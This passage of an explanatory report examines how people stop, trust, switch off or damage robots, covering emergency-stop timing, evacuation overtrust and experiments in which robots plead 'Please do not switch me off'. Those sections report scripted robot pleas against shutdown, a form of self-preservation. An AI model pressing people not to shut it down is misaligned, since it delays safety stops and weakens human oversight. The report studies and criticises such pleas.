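Once someone has decided to press, the time to reach the button depends on how far away it is and how big it is. Helander and colleagues used Fitts' law, a well-established formula for aimed movements:

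Tm = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the button's size and I is a constant of about 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. For a button 5 cm wide and 40 cm away, the formula gives a time of 0.22 to 0.37 seconds.

Fukaya's measurements agree well with this. Moving the hand away from the button added about 0.3 seconds to the average response time, raising it from 0.39 to 0.72 seconds when people had no other task and from 0.61 to 0.92 seconds when they were reading.

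Fukaya also tried attaching the button to the robot's arm, under the participant's hand, so that a runaway robot would push the button against the hand and stop itself. Instead, people felt the movement and pressed the button with a finger. This was slightly faster than holding a separate button, but one participant found it tiring to keep an arm in that position.

All of these times apply only if the person already knows where the button is. Fitts' law doesn't cover looking around a room for one, or unlocking a phone and finding the right app, as someone may have to do when a restaurant robot misbehaves. Either could easily take longer than the rest of the response.

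A person may also be unsure whether the control has worked. The operator who stopped the robot near the dancer's legs recalled thinking, "my God, I haven't pressed it properly", even though the power had gone off with a loud clunk. The team later suggested that people practise pressing the button so they know how it feels. This would take a few minutes with a trained operator but is hardly possible with the public.

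A person can say "stop" without reaching for anything, but the robot still has to respond quickly. When the robot in Mirror Eyes heard the word, it put down whatever it was holding before it stopped. This is sensible when the robot is holding a bottle, but the delay would make it a poor emergency stop.

### How far the robot travels

A robot keeps moving at full speed until the stop takes effect, and then it has to brake. If it slows down evenly, its average speed while braking is half its original speed. The total distance is therefore

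distance = speed × (reaction time + ½ × braking time)

Suppose a person takes 1.0 second to react and the robot then takes 0.4 seconds to brake. At 1.5 m/s, the robot travels 1.5 metres before braking and 0.3 metres while braking, or 1.8 metres in total. At 0.25 m/s, it travels 0.3 metres in total.

| Robot's speed | Distance while the person reacts | Distance while the robot brakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
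| 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m | 0.3 m | 1.8 m |
| 0.4 m/s, as in CALM | 0.4 m | 0.08 m | 0.48 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.05 m | 0.3 m |

These numbers are illustrative, and real robots often need longer to brake from higher speeds. A wireless stop may add a delay while the signal travels and the robot processes it. In this example, the robot covers most of the distance while the person is reacting. At 1.5 m/s, halving the reaction time would save 75 cm, compared with 15 cm for halving the braking time. Reducing the robot's speed shortens the stopping distance even when the person is slow to react.

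Safety bodies have used the same reasoning to limit the speed of industrial robot arms while someone is programming or repairing them. NIOSH, the US government's institute for workplace safety research, advised running robots at reduced speeds "consistent with adequate worker response", but that wording doesn't specify how slow a response to plan for.

Helander and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues that measured how quickly people stop a robot that moves unexpectedly. Participants pressed a button on a hand-held control that should have raised a robot arm, but the arm moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button, which was a common cause of accidents in an earlier Swedish study. On average, participants hit the stop 0.53 seconds after the arm began to move. To allow for slower people, the researchers added two standard deviations, which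 gave 1.42 seconds.

A worker's face might be 20 to 30 cm from the robot they are programming. The table shows how far a robot arm would move in 1.42 seconds at several speed limits that organisations or researchers had adopted or proposed by 1989.

| Speed limit | Source | Distance in 1.42 s |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cm/s | Japan Industrial Safety and Health Association | 20 cm |
| About 15 cm/s | Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company | 22 cm |
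| 17 cm/s | Beauchamp | 24 cm |
| 25 cm/s | American national standard, also endorsed internationally | 36 cm |

At 25 cm/s, the arm would reach a slow worker's face before they pressed the button. Helander and colleagues called that limit "clearly arbitrary" and thought that, of the official limits, only the Japanese figure came from an experiment on people. Beauchamp recommended 17 cm/s for robots without a dead-man switch, a control that stops the robot as soon as the operator lets go.

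Even the Japanese limit leaves little margin. The 1.42 seconds ends when the person presses the button, so a robot that then took 0.4 seconds to brake at a steady rate would travel almost 3 cm further. The spread of response times in Sugimoto's experiment was also nearly as large as the average. Since nobody can respond in less than zero seconds, some people must have been much slower than the rest, and a limit based on the average would not have protected them.

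These limits were meant for trained workers within arm's length of a machine that could crush them, so they don't apply directly to a humanoid in a shop. But the humanoid in CALM, which moved at a slow walking pace, would cover 57 cm in the same 1.42 seconds.

### When the danger seems real

None of these experiments made people believe a robot was about to injure them while also giving them a way to stop or destroy it. Sugimoto's probably came closest, because the arm moved towards people who had told it to go up. Even so, people in a laboratory may assume the experimenter has made sure nothing can go wrong.

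The small robot in Fukaya's preliminary tests hardly seemed dangerous, because it looked weak enough to hold back by hand. To make the danger more realistic, Fukaya used a larger robot in the main experiment, one that could have injured someone. Fukaya kept participants outside its range, with only an outstretched hand touching it, so they could concentrate on the task without having to protect themselves.

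Fear could speed up or slow down people's responses. A frightened person may press stop on weaker evidence, which would save some of the seconds that people spent waiting in Mirror Eyes. They may also freeze, or protect themselves by pulling their hands back, away from the button. The dancer in the near-collision drew in both arms as the robot approached, which is a natural reaction but would have been the wrong movement for reaching a stop button.

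## Do people in an emergency trust a robot too much to stop it?

Fear doesn't always make people want to stop a robot. Someone afraid of a fire, for example, may turn to a robot for help and rely on it for too long. Most of the evidence comes from research on evacuations, because engineers hope to station robots in tall buildings to guide people to the exits.

### The guide robot and the smoke

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after watching it make mistakes. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them the study's real purpose. A hidden researcher controlled a brightly coloured robot, with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on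 its side, as it led each volunteer to a conference room.

Some volunteers saw the robot go straight to the room. Others followed it into the wrong room, where it circled twice before moving on. For several more, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

Each volunteer then completed a survey and read a magazine article in the conference room with the door closed, while the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had bright red lights and was pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer had come in through a different door, and exit signs marked the way to it.

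All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller tests of different failures. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it and three left through the marked exit. The three who left must have been in the smaller tests. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, a later article by members of the same group (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018), reports that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who had not, which is one person more than in Robinette's count.

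The experiment is good evidence that most people in that hallway would follow the robot, but these groups are small, and some might well refuse. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had just gone to the wrong room, 13 people in a row would still follow it about 5% of the time.

In one of the smaller tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in and no visible exit. Most people still didn't leave the way they had come. According to Georgia Tech, volunteers questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors like this during the emergency itself.

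Most volunteers said afterwards that they had noticed the robot's earlier mistake. When the researchers asked whether they had trusted it, 81% said that following it meant they had. Wagner and colleagues suspect that these people inferred their trust from what they had done. Several volunteers dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others had seen and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger. Many hadn't noticed the exit sign because they were looking almost entirely at the robot.

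### Why a failure mattered more on a screen

The same group got a very different result online. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people had to find their way out of two virtual buildings, and before each one they chose whether to use a guide robot. In the first building, the robot led them straight to the exit, took a route about three times as long, or stopped in a corner with no exit. It always performed the same way in the second building, but participants didn't know it would.

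In one experiment, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus for getting out within 30 seconds, which shrank to nothing by 90 seconds. In the other, 129 people were told to act as they would in a real emergency and to assume they would survive only if they got out in time. The table shows how many of the people who used the robot in the first building chose it again.

| Stakes | Chose it again after good guidance | Chose it again after a failure | Said they trusted it after a failure |
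|---|---|---|---|
| $1 bonus | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Simulated survival | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

When only money was at stake, people often used a robot they said they didn't trust. Some were curious, and others thought poor help was better than none. The difference between the good and bad robots (83% against 70%) could easily be due to chance (p = 0.172).

The survival story made people more cautious from the start. About 70% used the robot in the first building, compared with 85% in the bonus version, and many said they didn't want to trust a machine with their lives. About half of those who had used the robot stopped using it after a failure.

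So a simulated emergency made people less forgiving of a robot that had performed badly, whereas smoke in a real hallway seemed to make its mistakes irrelevant. The order of events probably doesn't explain the difference. Wagner and colleagues describe another simulation that closely resembled the hallway experiment. A robot took a needlessly long route to a meeting room, then reappeared during an unexpected emergency, and people who had seen it get lost were much less likely to follow it.

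How the choice was presented may matter more. The simulations asked people directly whether they wanted the robot's help, and the survival version told them that about half of people got out without it. In the hallway, nobody asked people whether they wanted the robot's help. They opened the door to smoke, an alarm and a brightly lit robot, and had to think of the other exit themselves.

The robot's physical presence may also have made people more compliant. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people were willing to throw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it told them over video. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem and colleagues, 2015) also used a real robot, and according to Robinette and colleagues' summary, people carried out its odd request even after it had made errors. Salem and colleagues treated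 compliance as a measure of trust, but the bonus experiment shows that this can be misleading.

It is also easier to take chances in a simulation, because "dying" has no real consequences. Robinette and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether simulations or in-person experiments come closer to how people would behave in a real emergency. The group has since turned to virtual reality. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) calls in-person evacuation experiments "a daunting task", partly because the emergency has to seem real.

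### Stress can make people cling to a robot or turn on it

Hu, Ryu and colleagues (2023), in *Nudging or Waiting?*, studied people who had a reason to ignore a guide robot. Twenty participants, with an average age of about 22, had three minutes to escape from a smoky school in a game on a laboratory computer. They could earn money by collecting items on the way, but lost it all if they didn't get out in time.

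Each participant played twice, with a different route and robot each time. The "nudging" robot set off for the exit at once and came back only if it lost sight of the person. It never touched anyone. The "waiting" robot stayed close to the person until they pressed a button to start the evacuation.

Two of the 20 participants escaped in the first round and 17 in the second. Success did not differ strongly between the robots. When time ran out in the first round, people with the nudging robot had 17% of the distance left on average and people with the waiting robot had 36%, but this difference could be chance in such a small group (p = 0.077). Participants also rated the nudging robot as more helpful and trustworthy in the first round, but not in the second. Having the robot take the lead seems to have helped mainly when people didn't know what they were doing.

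Their comments show that stress could increase both reliance on the robot and impatience with it. Fourteen of the 20 followed the robot more readily when they thought the danger had increased. One hurried because the smoke seemed to be getting thicker, although it never changed. Some felt unable to decide for themselves and relied on the robot blindly. But half the participants became less tolerant of its mistakes. One who reached a dead end said, "Where is the robot? I'll punch the robot!"

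People may have followed the robot more out of uncertainty than stress. Fifteen participants said they knew little about the building or lacked confidence, and 13 stopped following the robot as soon as they saw the exit. They were still under the same time pressure, but they no longer needed a guide.

### Other reasons to follow a bad robot

The volunteers in the hallway may have trusted the researchers rather than the robot. Anyone who signs up for a university study can reasonably assume that nobody will lead them into a fire. One participant in the bonus experiment said they didn't trust the robot but did trust its programmers. Still, some volunteers in the hallway accepted the robot's guidance even though an experimenter had told them it was broken, which they wouldn't have done if they had simply taken the experimenter's word.

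People also defer to robots when they don't know they are in an experiment. Wagner and colleagues describe a study in which a robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and individuals about 80% of the time when it looked like a food delivery robot. Fifteen people identified the robot as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them still let it in. If they thought of this before they opened the door, noticing the threat didn't make them refuse. But holding a door open is an ordinary courtesy, and refusing can feel rude.

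It is harder to rule out that volunteers followed the robot because they thought the danger was staged. Wagner and colleagues report that volunteers followed it whether or not they found the emergency realistic, but almost everyone followed it, so there were hardly any refusals to compare. Even people who found the smoke convincing may have assumed that the building was basically safe.

The lack of an obvious alternative probably explains much of why people followed the robot. Many volunteers missed the exit sign, and the way back to the door they knew led through the smoke, so even someone with no opinion about the robot might sensibly have headed away from the smoke. Wagner and colleagues accept that people who don't realise they have a choice may not be showing trust at all. The dark room is stronger evidence of overtrust because it had no visible way out. Even in that case, some of the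 people who didn't leave may have been waiting for better instructions.

People in an emergency can follow other people instead of a robot. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that, contrary to common belief, evacuees tend to form crowds and follow them calmly. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot whose directions conflicted with the movement of a crowd. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained itself. A true explanation is useful, but a faulty robot might also give a convincing one.

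### When a robot apologises

Robots can regain some trust after a mistake without becoming more reliable. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot in a calm laboratory. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall they were building in one task, and went to a storage area to count the remaining bricks in the other. When it failed, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

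Trust, measured with a 14-item questionnaire, fell sharply after the robot failed. Its apology then produced a 44% recovery in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. The recovery came mostly from items about interaction and communication, while ratings of the robot's competence recovered only partly. This suggests the apology improved people's view of the robot's manner more than their view of its ability.

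*When should a robot apologize* found that a robot's attempts to repair trust worked better when it delayed them than when it made them early. A well-timed apology would help people trust a reliable robot again after a rare error, but it could also persuade someone to give a robot that keeps failing another chance when they ought to walk away or stop it.

### What this means for someone who could press stop

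None of the evacuation experiments gave people a way to stop the robot. They could only choose whether to follow it, and the apparent danger came from a fire, not the robot. Robinette and colleagues contrast this with experiments by Desai and colleagues, in which operators could take control and typically stopped using a robot's autonomous mode when it performed poorly. A person with a working control may therefore respond to a robot's mistakes more readily than the volunteers in the hallway did.

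A bystander who doesn't know about the control is more like those volunteers. If people can overlook a marked exit because they are watching a robot, they can probably overlook a stop button on the wall behind them. Pointing to the button and shouting "press that" may help more than shouting that the robot is dangerous, because it tells them what they can do.

Experience may also help. In Hu and colleagues' game, escapes rose from two to 17 after a single failed attempt, though participants had also learned how the game worked and how little time they had. A short drill might help restaurant staff in a similar way.

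Someone who has begun to doubt a robot should treat a recent mistake as a reason to stop it sooner. In the hallway, most people remembered the mistake but acted as if it were irrelevant to what the robot would do next. An apology or a confident gesture is weak evidence that the robot has fixed the fault.

How readily people should press the stop button also depends on whether anyone needs the robot. Stopping a dancing robot in a restaurant only interrupts the entertainment for a few minutes. A guide robot in a fire may be steering people away from a blocked staircase, so a false stop could send them the wrong way. But if the robot is clearly leading people into a dead end, a person who quietly leaves by another exit saves only themselves, because the people behind them may keep following the robot until somebody stops it or tells them where to go.

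## Why do people hesitate to switch off a robot that objects?

Someone who has decided to stop a robot may still hesitate if it asks them not to. Researchers have studied this by having people work or play with a robot for a few minutes and then telling or allowing them to switch it off. In two experiments, about a third of the people who heard a robot plead to stay on left it on. In another, everyone switched it off, but some groups took almost three times as long as others.

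### The media equation

The usual explanation for this hesitation is the media equation, the hypothesis that people apply the social rules they use with humans to computers and robots. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in a 1996 book that for thousands of years only humans showed rich social behaviour, so our brains respond to anything that talks and reacts as if it were a person. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers and gave them the polite feedback they would give a person face to face.

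People don't switch each other off, so they have no ordinary social rule for it. The nearest comparisons are killing someone and putting them to sleep. The media equation therefore predicts that people will be reluctant to switch off a robot, especially if it behaves like a person or objects. But people switch off phones and televisions every day without hesitating, and that habit may override the reluctance.

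*Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) tested whether a robot's personality affects how long people hesitate to switch it off. The title comes from the song that the computer HAL sings in *2001: A Space Odyssey* while an astronaut shuts it down. Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a game about finding a hidden colour code, with a 38 cm tall robot with a cat's face. The robot made either good or poor suggestions, and was either agreeable, asking politely if it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn.

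Before the game, participants read in their instructions that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards, which would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter gave the order by walkie-talkie, the robot began to beg, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" Participants switched it off by turning a dial. The robot's speech slowed as they turned the dial and sped up again if they turned it back.

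All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. The table shows how long they took on average.

| Robot's suggestions | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 11.8 s | 17.7 s |
| Good | 15.3 s | 34.5 s |

Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average, so people spent most of this time listening to the robot or making up their minds. Both good suggestions (p = 0.048) and agreeableness (p = 0.015) made them slower. But each group with the clever robot had only eight people, and the researchers advised treating the results "with great care".

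People took longer to switch off the clever robot even though they reported enjoying the game less with it, so enjoyment doesn't explain the delay. They may have felt they owed the robot something for its help. Reeves and Nass had found that people gave more help to a computer that had worked hard for them. People may also have assumed that a clever robot was more expensive. Bartneck and colleagues thought it more likely that the clever robot seemed more alive, but they hadn't asked participants whether it did.

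Because the robot begged in every group, the experiment can't show whether begging slowed anyone down. Switching the robot off was also more drastic than an emergency stop, which doesn't normally erase a robot's memory and allows someone to restart it afterwards.

### When the robot asks to stay on

Horstmann and colleagues tested the effect of a plea by having the robot make one to only half of their participants. The final sample was 85 people, nearly all students, who spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each planned a week of activities with it and then answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. In the social version, the robot joked and talked about itself, claiming to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself. In the functional version, it recorded each answer and moved on.

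An experimenter then said over a loudspeaker, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For half the participants, the robot cried out, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that "it will not brighten up again".

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it (p < 0.001). The other 30 tried to switch it off, but on average they hesitated for longer than people who had heard no plea (10.0 seconds against 4.7, timed from when the robot finished speaking).

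| Earlier interaction | Average delay after a plea | Average delay without a plea |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 6.2 s | 5.1 s |
| Functional | 14.4 s | 4.3 s |

The robot's plea made a clear difference to how long people hesitated only after a functional interaction, although the researchers had expected the longest hesitation when a sociable robot pleaded. Times varied widely among people who heard the plea after a functional interaction, with a standard deviation of 15.4 seconds, so a few very slow people probably raised the average.

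The robot's earlier manner clearly affected how long people hesitated, but not clearly whether they switched it off. About a quarter of the 21 people who heard the sociable robot plead left it on, which implies that roughly eight of the 22 who heard the functional one did so. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The headline of The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) therefore goes further than the data in saying that people are less likely to switch off such robots.

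Horstmann and colleagues concluded that their results support the media equation. The effect of the plea does support it, since hearing a machine object changed what people did. But the theory also led them to expect that a more humanlike robot would be harder to switch off, and they found no sign of this. Most people who heard the plea also tried to switch the robot off within seconds, which they would be unlikely to do to a frightened person. The media equation therefore seems to describe a tendency that people can overrule.

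People in Horstmann's experiment were free to leave the robot on, but Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, directly told 106 Hungarian students to switch off a Nao when they finished a task. As each student was about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five students (33%) either told the experimenter they didn't want to switch it off or said they didn't know what to do. The robot pleaded with every student, so we can't tell how many would have hesitated anyway, but in Horstmann's experiment hardly anyone left a silent robot on.

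Őrsi and colleagues also varied the relationship between the person and the robot. Some students guided the robot across a board as its supervisor, some took turns with the robot guiding each other, and others only described a route for it. About the same proportion refused or were unsure in each group, but supervisors rejected the robot's plea faster than the others and took longer when they gave in to it. Being in charge may have made it easier to think of the robot as a tool.

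About a third of people gave in to Nao's plea in both experiments, but none of the 38 people with the cat-faced robot gave in. This is puzzling because if 30% of people would leave any pleading robot on, the chance that all 38 would switch it off is about one in a million. One possible reason is that Nao said it was afraid, while the cat-faced robot's reported lines expressed disbelief. The experiments also measured different things. Őrsi and colleagues counted anyone who said they were unsure, but a person alone in a room with the cat-faced robot could be unsure for half a minute and still count as having switched it off.

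Nao's humanlike shape may not matter much. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) had people give commands to a small robot that protested aloud against one command. In their initial results, people behaved much the same whether or not the robot looked human. In the follow-up *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz reported evidence that a protest in words can work without a voice. If this also applies to shutdown, a plea on a screen might make people hesitate too. But these robots objected to a task, and people may respond differently when a robot objects to its own shutdown.

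### Why people held back

Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who had left the robot on why they had done so, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it because it had said it was afraid. Six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two wondered whether it would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised.

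Empathy was the most common reason people gave for leaving the robot on, but it doesn't explain how long the others took to switch it off. People liked the sociable robot more, and those who liked it more felt more stress after the decision, but liking it had no detectable effect on how long they hesitated.

Surprise explains the delays better. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people who had met the functional robot thought of it as a machine, and then had to make sense of an emotional outburst that didn't fit. People who had heard the robot joke about pizza had less to reconsider. In Őrsi's interviews, 51 of the 106 students mentioned surprise. If surprise is the main cause, the delay should shrink once people have heard the plea a few times. Restaurant staff would soon learn to ignore it, but it would still surprise new customers. None of these experiments tested this by repeating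 the plea.

Politeness is the explanation closest to the media equation. It's rude to do something a person has asked you not to do, unless you have a good reason. But politeness is hard to separate from empathy in these experiments, because the robot both asked to stay on and said it was afraid. Researchers could separate them by having one robot ask to stay on without giving a reason and another say only that it is afraid.

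Few people mentioned a fear of doing something wrong, perhaps because the experimenter had given them permission to switch the robot off. One said she hadn't been sure how to operate it, and six of Őrsi's students worried about ruining their robots. This fear could matter more in a restaurant, where a customer has no such permission and may wonder who will pay for a broken robot.

Some participants may have hesitated because they weren't sure what the experimenter wanted. Horstmann and colleagues asked people to rate the loudspeaker message on a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice). Answers averaged 2.9 and varied widely, so people had understood the message differently. Őrsi's instruction was clearer, but a robot that suddenly pleads can look like part of the test, and asking the experimenter is then sensible.

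When students in Őrsi's experiment were unsure, the experimenter told them that they could safely switch the robot off and wouldn't harm it, and all the students eventually switched it off. This suggests that their doubt was easy to resolve. A colleague in a restaurant might help a hesitant person in the same way by saying "it's fine, turn it off".

Őrsi and colleagues also found that students who reported more tension over the plea were less likely to switch the robot off. They suggest these students may have been too shocked to act, or may have obeyed the robot. But two of the four questions that measured tension asked how unsure students had been about switching it off and how hard it had been to choose between the robot and the experimenter. Students who had just told the experimenter they didn't know what to do would naturally score high on these two questions, so the result is weak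 evidence that tension stops people from acting.

People's views of robots matter too. In Horstmann's experiment, the plea had no detectable effect on how long people hesitated among those with very negative attitudes towards robots or little interest in technology. Őrsi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Spatola in which people who believed that mind and body are separate were more likely to switch off a protesting robot. Most of Horstmann's students were taking technical degrees, so the general public might hesitate less.

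### Would people hesitate if someone were in danger?

In all these experiments, the robot was harmless and nobody was in a hurry. Horstmann's participants lost nothing by leaving it on, so even slight sympathy could be enough to keep them from switching it off. Someone whose friend is under a robot's arm has a much stronger reason to act.

The plea in Horstmann's experiment added about five seconds to the average delay, long enough for a robot moving at 0.4 m/s, like the one in CALM, to travel about two metres. But the participants were deciding at leisure, and would probably have been much quicker in an emergency. Even without a plea, they took 4.7 seconds to press the button, about nine times as long as people took to stop Sugimoto's robot arm when it moved towards them. Adding five seconds to the reaction times from industrial experiments would therefore be a mistake.

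A plea could still make people wait for clearer signs of danger before pressing the stop button, as a manager's blame can, because it makes stopping the robot needlessly feel worse. This matters when a robot is moving a little oddly near a child and nobody is sure whether anything is wrong, but not when it is visibly crushing someone, because the danger is then clear enough that people would press the button anyway.

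Surprise may work differently, because an unexpected plea distracts even a person who has already decided to press the button. The plea also takes several seconds to say, which Horstmann and colleagues left out of their measurements. A robot can keep moving while it talks, so someone who politely hears it out will be several seconds slower to stop it.

Fear could make people either more or less responsive to a robot's plea. In Hu and colleagues' evacuation game, stress made some people rely blindly on a guide robot and others lose patience with it. The person in danger will probably care less about the robot's feelings than a bystander, but the bystander may be the only one who can reach the button. In the dance workshop, the woman who held the stop button hesitated to use it even though her robot hadn't spoken.

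A better test would use virtual reality. Participants with a stop button could watch a robot move towards a virtual person, with the danger obvious in some trials and ambiguous in others. In half of the trials, the robot would plead as they reached for the button. If the plea slowed them only when the danger was ambiguous, that would support the idea that pleas raise people's threshold for pressing. If it slowed them equally in both cases, surprise would be the better explanation.

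Many people in Horstmann's experiment had trouble with the off button, even though the experimenter had pointed it out and explained how it worked. Pressing it once made Nao give a status report, and people had to hold it down to shut the robot off. Only 36 of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off managed it on the first attempt. Twenty-seven needed two or three attempts, eight needed between four and seven, and the experimenter had to help 11 people. The recorded delays end at the first press, so they don't include the time spent on further attempts. In an emergency, a button that people don't know how to use could easily delay the shutdown more than a plea would.

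### Dying or going to sleep

A robot can also upset people by the way it moves as it shuts down, even if it never speaks. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 undergraduates spent about two minutes sorting screws while a robotic arm leaned towards them, scanned the screws and nodded, as if it were interested. A researcher then asked them to switch the arm off to "prevent overheating". For half of them, all the motors lost power at once and the arm collapsed, while for the other half it slowly folded in on itself before the motors switched off.

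| What people said or rated | Arm collapsed | Arm folded slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Described the shutdown in negative terms, such as "dying" | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Suggested changing the movement | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| How likeable it was (out of 5) | 3.49 | 3.84 |
| How alive it seemed (out of 5) | 2.68 | 3.09 |
| How intelligent it seemed (out of 5) | 3.05 | 3.61 |

One student found the arm's collapse "tragic", and another said the arm looked helpless. Students who saw the arm fold mostly said it was going to sleep or returning to its place. Several who saw the collapse suggested a movement very much like the fold, which they hadn't seen.

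The students switched the arm off only once, just after it had spent two minutes acting interested in people. Those gestures may have encouraged them to see the collapse as a death, and an arm that had only moved boxes might have upset them less. Oberlender and Erel didn't measure hesitation, and the students saw the collapse only after they had pressed the switch. Someone who has seen a robot "die" might be slower to switch it off again, or might get used to it after a week, but nobody has tested this.

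So people who switch off a home robot every night would probably rather see it fold up than collapse, and a controlled movement may also keep it from falling on something. But the folding arm seemed more alive and more intelligent. In Bartneck's experiment, people took longer to switch off the more intelligent robot, so a gentle shutdown could make people a little more reluctant to switch a robot off.

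The more serious problem is that a robot keeps moving while it folds. If someone presses the button because a robot's arm is pushing against a person, a graceful fold could push harder or trap that person's hand. Designers can largely avoid this by separating the ordinary off switch from the emergency stop. The off switch can start any movement people like, but the emergency stop should end dangerous motion as fast as the robot safely can, even if the robot then looks as if it has died.

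### Should a robot be able to protest?

There are good reasons to let a robot object. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz expect that people will sometimes give robots commands that the robots should object to. For example, a kitchen robot might be carrying hot oil when someone reaches for its off switch, and a warning would be useful. A robot that seems to have feelings may also be better company. Bartneck and colleagues recommended making robots intelligent and agreeable so that people would see them as alive, though their own results suggest that such robots are harder to switch off.

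A plea such as "I'm afraid of the dark" is harder to defend, because it contains no information about whether stopping the robot is safe and works by making the listener feel guilty or confused. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* reports that AI researchers worry about the consequences of people deferring to robots in this way. Children and people who have grown attached to the robot may be among the most likely to give in, though most participants in these experiments were students who had just met it.

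A true warning can also delay a stop. Someone who hears "I'm holding hot oil" has to work out whether the oil or the robot is the greater danger. It would be better for the robot to give the warning when it picks up the oil, so that people nearby already know, and for its makers to design an emergency stop that doesn't make it drop the pan. When someone uses the ordinary off switch, a short factual warning is reasonable, much as a computer warns about unsaved work.

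Once someone presses the emergency stop, the robot should halt without asking them to confirm or reconsider. This requires the stop to work independently of the software that produces the robot's speech. That independence would also help if an AI system tried to prevent its own shutdown by means other than speech.

Őrsi and colleagues suggest that teaching staff how robots work would make a robot's pleas less unsettling, though they say this needs testing. A manager could also have staff practise switching the robot off several times while it pleads. If surprise causes much of the delay, they should already be faster by the second or third attempt. They would also learn whether they have to press the button or hold it down.

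## When will people damage or destroy a robot?

People break robots for different reasons, some better studied than others. Some people do it because they are told to, which two Dutch experiments tested on 45 people in total. Others attack a robot unprompted, and researchers have watched hundreds of children do this. People may also hit a robot because they think it is about to hurt them. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on that, and videos of frightening robots mostly show people dodging or holding the machine, not breaking it.

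### Hurting a robot on instruction

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory task. The man was an actor and felt nothing. In *Robot Abuse*, Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005) put a small Lego robot in his place. They told participants that the robot's new learning algorithm was sensitive to electricity, and told them to add 15 volts after every mistake. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms harder, begged them to stop and complained that its circuits couldn't handle the voltage. If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to go on, up to three times.

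In Bartneck and Hu's (2008) robot experiment, all 20 participants went to the maximum of 450 volts. The robot was on the table in front of them, so the fairer comparison is with the version of Milgram's experiment in which the human victim was in the same room. In that version, 40% went to the maximum. The often-quoted figure of 65% comes from a version in which the victim sat in another room. *Exploring the abuse of robots*, which reports the robot experiment, also cites a virtual reality version by Slater and colleagues, in which 17 of the 23 people who could see a virtual character gave it the highest shock.

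The result with the robot is too far above Milgram's to be due to chance. But the participants were students and staff at a Dutch technical university, whereas Milgram's were Americans tested some forty years earlier. The participants in the robot study may also have assumed that no engineer would let a stranger ruin a working robot. The researchers concluded that people worry less about abusing robots than about abusing other people, which limits the media equation. Participants showed compassion for the robot, but they always continued when the experimenter urged them to.

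Everyone reached 450 volts, so the experiment couldn't show how much further they would have gone. In the next experiment, reported in *To kill a mockingbird robot*, Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007) asked 25 design students to do something irreversible. They gave each student a flashlight and a toy-like crawling robot that moved towards light. For some students, both of the robot's light sensors worked well and it followed the beam. For the others, the researchers turned one sensor down as far as it would go, so the robot wandered about.

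After three minutes, a computer announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter gave the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot so that it couldn't pass on its "genes" to the next generation. The student had to keep hitting it until it stopped moving and its lights went out. If the student hesitated, the experimenter repeated the instruction, and would have given up only after three refusals in a row.

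| Average (standard deviation) | Wandering robot, 11 students | Light-following robot, 14 students |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent it seemed, out of 7 | 2.50 (0.91) | 3.63 (1.03) |
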